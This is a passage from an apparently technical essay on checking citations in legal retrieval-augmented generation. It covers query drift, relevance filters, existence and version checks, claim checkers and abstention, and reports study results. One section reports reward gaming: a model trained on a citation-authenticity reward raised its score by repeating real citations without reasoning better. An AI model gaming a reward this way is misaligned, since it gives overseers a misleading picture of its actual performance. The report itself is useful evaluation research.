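Suppose the first search for the Veterans Affairs appeal fails, and the model rewrites the question as "time limit for a notice of appeal from a civil judgment in federal court". The new query is closer to the wording of the statute, but it no longer mentions that the opponent is a federal agency. The search returns § 2107(a), and a judge that reads only the new query has good reason to accept it. If the generator relies on that section, it will answer 30 days and cite a real provision that does not apply to this appeal.

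A rewrite can also replace one legal concept with another. One of the Japanese questions used by Nguyen and colleagues asks whether an owner who leased out an item can sue to recover possession after a thief steals it from the lessee. Under the relevant article, a person can acquire possession through an agent. The model's rewrite instead based the claim on ownership and added an exception for people who acquire goods in good faith. Both points are plausible in a discussion of stolen property, but they direct the search toward other articles.

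Adding facts to a query is as risky as dropping them. One of LegalMALR's rewriting roles makes implicit conditions explicit, including who the parties are. This helps if the model infers those conditions correctly, but if it wrongly assumes that a dispute is between private parties, the search may miss the rule for public bodies.

The risk seems to grow with the number of rounds. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) found that model-generated queries stayed almost identical to the original question at first but began to drift at the third search. The system then missed needed documents and rarely went on to answer correctly. This is a reason to allow only a few rounds and to base each rewrite on the user's own question instead of the previous rewrite.

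Searching with the original question as well offers some protection. Lin and colleagues do this automatically in the first round, so the model starts with results for what the user asked. The system can also list the parties, place, dates and stage of the case before the first search, then check each rewrite for changed or added facts.

A search query can leave out some of these facts as long as the judge and the generator still receive the user's full question. A shorter query may even retrieve better results.

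## What the filter guarantees and which checks must be added

A relevance filter guarantees only that the generator does not receive the sections the judge rejected. It does not constrain what the generator writes, so even an error-free filter couldn't rule out invented or misapplied citations.

Suppose that in the Veterans Affairs appeal the judge correctly keeps § 2107 and discards the deadlines for criminal appeals. The answer can still go wrong in several ways:

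- The generator cites from memory and adds "§ 2107(e)", which does not exist.
- It misreads § 2107(b) as giving 60 days only to the agency, when the subsection gives them to every party.
- It chooses the wrong subsection and answers 30 days, citing (a).
- The search missed Rule 4(a)(4), so the generator ignores a motion that restarted the time to appeal.

Generators sometimes add material from memory. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) splits answers about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code into individual claims. When GPT-5 answered GDPR questions from vector search results, about 14% of its claims had no support in the retrieved text. More than half of those unsupported claims were correct, so the model had probably remembered them.

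Models also misapply sections they are given. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) draws 1,670 test cases from the decisions of three Thai courts. In one setting, the models received exactly the sections that the court had relied on, as they would after a perfect search and a perfect filter, so no filter could have prevented the errors they still made. In this setting, on the 500 cases of the benchmark's leaderboard, the 13 proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, and the 20 open-weight models in 39% to 79%.

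### The Ontario tenancy study

Asaria and colleagues asked whether a small model needs extra training, retrieval or both to cite Ontario's tenancy law correctly. They divided the Residential Tenancies Act and its main regulation into 358 provisions, one per section. They took 27 real questions from tenant-law websites that named the relevant provision. An answer earned one point for the right section and subsection, and half a point for the right section alone.

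The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The researchers compared four versions, two of them with both five and ten retrieved provisions:

| Version | Provisions retrieved | Recall | Citation score | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | – | 0.00 | 81% |
| Extra training only | None | – | 0.148 | 14.8% |
| Retrieval only | 5 | 0.815 | 0.44 | 0% |
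| Retrieval only | 10 | 0.889 | 0.37 | 0% |
| Training and retrieval | 5 | 0.815 | 0.333 | 0% |
| Training and retrieval | 10 | 0.889 | 0.481 | 0% |

The zero rates of invented citations follow from the design. The prompt told the model to cite only from the retrieved provisions, and the researchers checked citations against the same collection, so any citation copied from the prompt passes. But the prompt instruction doesn't guarantee zero. A variant with more training examples had invented citations for 3.7% of questions, or about one in 27. To guarantee zero, software has to block every citation that is not among the supplied provisions.

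Eliminating invented citations did not make the citations correct. The best score, 0.481, was well below the researchers' target of 0.70. For about three questions, the governing section was not among the ten retrieved results, and the model cited a real section on a related topic instead.

These misses do not appear to be the main source of error, although Asaria and colleagues say they are. In their results, the best version earned about 13 of 27 points, and missing sections can explain only about 3 of the 14 points it lost. It lost the rest on questions where the governing section was in the prompt but the model chose another section or left out the subsection.

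With retrieval only, the score fell from 0.44 to 0.37 when the model received ten provisions instead of five, even though the governing section was present for about two more questions. The researchers suggest that the extra provisions distracted the model, which would fit Amiraz and colleagues' experiments on distracting passages. But the drop is only two points. If the two settings were equally good and chance decided two questions, both questions would go to the same setting half the time.

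The trained model instead gained about four points with ten provisions. The researchers think the training taught it to choose better from a longer list. This result is also weak evidence, because if chance decided four questions, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

The best score is probably too high as well, because the researchers chose that version using the same 27 questions they scored it on. It scored 0.327 on 150 questions a language model had written from the statute. Nobody had yet verified the answer key for the real questions. The results convincingly show a large gap between the versions with and without retrieval, but they don't reliably rank the versions with retrieval.

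### A limit on the citation score

Asaria and colleagues express the two conditions for a correct citation as a bound:

Citation score ≤ recall@k × P(selected | retrieved)

Recall@k is the chance that the governing section is among the *k* results. P(selected | retrieved) is the chance that the generator cites that section when it is among them. The researchers did not measure this second probability, but dividing the score by recall gives a rough estimate. For retrieval only, the estimate is 0.54 with five provisions and 0.42 with ten. For the best version, it is also 0.54, so a perfect search would raise that version's score only to about 0.54 if the generator selected no better than before.

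A relevance judge adds another step at which the governing section can be lost:

Citation score ≤ recall@k × P(kept | retrieved) × P(selected | kept)

Adding the judge can't raise the first factor, and the second is at most 1. The filter therefore improves the score only if P(selected | kept) exceeds P(selected | retrieved) divided by P(kept | retrieved).

Suppose a judge keeps the governing section 90% of the time. With ten provisions and no extra training, the generator's selection rate would have to rise from 0.42 to more than 0.46 for the filter to help, and to about 0.88 to reach the target of 0.70. The Ontario study had no relevance judge, so it doesn't show whether filtering can produce such a gain.

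Partial credit makes the bound approximate. Suppose the search finds the governing section for 24 of 27 questions. The model cites the exact subsection for 12 of them and only the right section, for half credit, for the other 12. The score is 18 out of 27, or 0.67. If "selected" means the exact subsection, the bound is 0.889 × 0.5 = 0.44, and the score exceeds it. If it means the right section, the bound is 0.889, and the score stays below it. The bound can also fail if the model earns points by citing from memory.

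### Checking that a provision exists

An existence check looks up each cited provision in an official, dated copy of the law. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version for Chinese statutes. It builds on the non-hallucinated statute rate, which tests the name, number and wording of each statute, and it accepts recognized alternative names for a law. Such a check can rule out invented citations if software blocks every citation that fails and the copy of the law is complete and current.

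The check also needs a precise citation. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested models on Taiwanese law and allowed them to leave out the article number when unsure. Three of the models then named an exact article only about 5% of the time, but about 86% of their remaining responses still referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". A lookup can't test such a general reference, so a system should treat the claim as uncited.

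Any copy of the law is probably incomplete. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked citations against 106,041 sections from 5,912 Thai laws and excluded those they couldn't check against this collection, such as citations to ministerial regulations. A working system also needs an "unknown" result for such citations. If its copy contains the US Code but not the federal court rules, it can't verify whether Rule 4(a)(1)(B) exists and shouldn't delete that citation as invented.

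The strongest models now rarely fail this check, even without retrieval. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited from memory, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an open-weight model, invented 53% of its citations. Across all 33 models, 82% of the invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited nonexistent sections of real laws. With a search tool, the rate of invented citations was at or near zero for all 13 proprietary models.

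Those same 13 models matched the court's citations much less well. With the search tool, their F1 scores were between 0.46 and 0.66, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 when they received the court's sections. The models usually cited more sections than the court did, and some of the extras were probably relevant, so these scores don't measure how often the models misapplied citations. But the gap shows that a perfect result on existence is weak evidence that a system has found the governing law.

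The copy of the statute must also be the version in force on the relevant date. In a 2014 Thai case, a woman claimed a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister's death. The court rejected the claim because the section then in force did not include siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that reads the current text wrongly answers that she is entitled to the money, and checking the section number does not catch the error.

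Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured this effect with 13 open-weight models. On 428 cases where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, reading the current text lowered the answers' average score by 0.45 points out of 10, but citation F1 fell by only 0.04. On 331 cases where only the wording had changed, the score did not fall. An amendment's length does not reliably indicate its importance. One change to Thailand's Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which removed a protection for buyers whose transfers a court had revoked under section 114.

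Checking citations against a copy that contains only current law causes the opposite mistake, because the system rejects citations to repealed sections that are correct for an older case. The system should keep every version with its start and end dates and look up the one that governs the case, which is often not the version in force on the day of the decision. In some of the Thai cases, the court applied a section that lawmakers had repealed before it ruled.

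### Checking the answer against its sources

Checking that a citation appears in the material the model received is stricter than checking that it exists. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used this stricter check on Italian tax court judgments in *From Judgments to Issues*. DeepSeek V3 read each judgment and listed the legal issues with their citations. A rule-based filter then searched the judgment for each citation by its text, by its standard identifier, and finally by its number and year.

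Experts checked the results for 50 judgments. Before filtering, 31 of 264 citations (11.7%) were hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of these, leaving 2 among the 228 remaining citations (0.9%). It also removed 7 of the 233 valid citations (3%).

Much of the improvement came from one unusual category, supposed "general principles" of law, which made up 20 of the 31 hallucinations. The filter compared these with a list of 182 principles that the experts had approved. Of the 11 hallucinated citations to statutes, court decisions and other sources, the filter caught 9. The other two combined a number and year from the judgment with the wrong court. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) has a category for a similar error, in which the case name and the citation number belong to two different real cases. A check should therefore confirm that all the parts of a citation belong to the same source.

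This filter doesn't test relevance either. After filtering, the experts considered only 72% to 74% of the model's citations relevant to the issue. Most of the others were real citations from the judgment that did not bear on that issue.

The equivalent check in a question-answering system compares each citation with the sections in the prompt. This blocks invented citations, but also correct ones to sections that aren't in the prompt. If the generator correctly cites § 2107(b) but the search missed it, the system could search for that subsection and add it to the prompt instead of discarding the citation.

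To test whether a provision supports what the answer says, automatic claim checkers split the answer into single claims and ask a language model whether the text supports each claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Das and colleagues tested RefChecker, a tool of this kind, against a legal expert's labels:

| Expert's label | GDPR claims | Precision | Recall | Luxembourg claims | Precision | Recall |
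|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 295 | 84.6% | 73.4% | 284 | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| Neither | 151 | 68.1% | 72.2% | 77 | 53.3% | 62.3% |
| Contradicted | 7 | 2.6% | 14.3% | 24 | 24.2% | 33.3% |

On the GDPR, the checker found one of the seven contradicted claims and wrongly flagged nearly 40 others. The whole test had only 31 contradicted claims. The checker used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model could do much better. The first row matters more in practice, because between 11% and 15% of the claims that the checker labeled as supported were not, and a system would let those claims through.

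Splitting answers into claims was more reliable. The paper reports an accuracy of about 98%, but its totals of 838 valid claims out of 968 work out to 87%.

The same study suggests that a relevance filter can't replace a claim checker. In all the systems, most claims that the automatic grader counted as wrong had support in relevant passages, which a filter would keep. But the grader counted a claim as wrong whenever the reference answer did not contain it, so many of these claims may have been true.

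A claim checker also needs the facts of the case. Given only § 2107(a) and the claim "you have 30 days to appeal", it could reasonably find the claim supported. If a claim fails the check, the system should remove or correct the statement along with the citation. Otherwise the reader sees the same false statement without a source, which Magesh and colleagues suspected had happened in some of Westlaw's answers.

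### Rewarding real citations during training

Developers can also build an existence check into training, by rewarding a model for the share of its citations that are real. Hu, Xiao and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model, and compared keeping the reward throughout with withdrawing it once progress stalled:

| Training | Authenticity reward | Score for applying statutes | Citations per answer |
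|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 |
| Reward kept throughout | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 |
| Reward withdrawn when progress stalled | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 |

When the reward was kept throughout training, the model learned to repeat real citations. It mentioned each correct and relevant statute 4.87 times on average, up from 1.21. Repetition raises the reward even if the number of invented citations stays the same. An answer with two real citations and two invented ones scores 0.5, but repeating the real ones until they have 14 mentions in total raises the score to 0.875.

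The researchers attribute the higher reward to this dilution. It is probably only part of the explanation, because multiplying the averages suggests that invented citations also fell, from roughly 1.5 to 0.8 per answer. But the model hardly improved at applying the law. Withdrawing the reward early enough limited the repetition and made the model slightly better at applying the law. Counting each provision only once would remove the incentive to repeat it.

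### When to abstain

Finding a failed citation is useful only if the system then responds sensibly. It can search again, give a narrower answer, ask for a missing fact or abstain, all of which Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend. However, many models answer when they should not.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures this with factual questions that the models must answer from memory. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

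A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The models answer questions from several fields, including law, without retrieved text, so the figures don't predict how often a legal system with retrieval will guess. But they show that changing the generator can greatly change how often a system abstains.

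*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested a situation closer to legal research. Each item was a passage from a US court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to choose the holding, or legal ruling, for which the court cited it. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right choice. Six language models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. They were mostly smaller, cheaper models that used little or no reasoning, so stronger ones may do better.

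Requiring a second model to agree reduced these errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a cheap model called pplx-decider chose the same option, that rate fell to 9.4%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%. However, the share of items sent to a person even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

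On these figures, the second model is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review. However, almost a third of the items had no correct option, so the benefit would be smaller in a system whose search failed less often.

Models also fill in facts that the user left out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites two studies from 2025. In one, by Yang and colleagues, models assumed the missing facts and answered 41.1% of the time. In the other, by Kirichenko and colleagues, training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining to answer, on average. In an appeal, the most dangerous assumptions would be that the opponent is a private party or that nobody filed a motion after judgment.

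Abstaining too often is also a failure. In the fire-safety tests by Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 13.4% of questions even when it had every document it needed.

Training can improve the balance between answering and abstaining. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained models to score other models' answers to questions on criminal law in Victoria. Each question came with ten passages, which either included or left out the one containing the answer. The scoring model was supposed to prefer a complete, well-supported answer when that passage was present and an abstention when it was absent. The best training method raised the share of correct preferences by up to 25.6 percentage points.

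When the researchers removed the passage with the answer, they also excluded all other passages from the same topic. The test therefore omits the hardest case for statutes, in which § 2107(a) is present and § 2107(b) is missing.

### Matching the checks to the failures

Software can check a provision's existence, date and place by comparing fields in a database. In the unemployment insurance test, STARA twice cited a provision from the wrong state, and comparing the state in the citation with the state in the question would have caught both errors. The comparison requires the place and date of the events, so the system may have to prompt the user for them.

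Missed exceptions are harder to detect because no field records that one rule overrides another. The system can load the whole section and the provisions it refers to, then test each condition against the facts, as LexGuard does for criminal statutes. This still fails if the exception is in a separate law that the section does not mention. For questions with serious consequences, a lawyer should therefore check which exceptions apply.

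The table shows what a relevance filter can do about each failure and which further check can catch it:

| Failure | Example in the Veterans Affairs appeal | Relevance filter alone | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent provision | "§ 2107(e)" | No, the generator can add it afterward | Existence check in a complete official copy |
| Outdated provision | The wording of § 2107(b) from before the 2011 amendment | Only if the judge sees the dates of the version and the case | Lookup of the version that governs the case |
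| Wrong jurisdiction | A state's deadline for appeals in its own courts | Only if the judge sees the court and place | Comparison of the provision's jurisdiction with the court in the case |
| Missed exception | § 2107(a) without (b) | Rarely, and it may remove the exception | Retrieval of linked provisions, then a test of each condition against the facts |
| Unsupported claim | § 2107(b) cited for "the deadline can never be extended" | No, it runs before the answer exists | Claim check against the cited text, with human review of doubtful cases |
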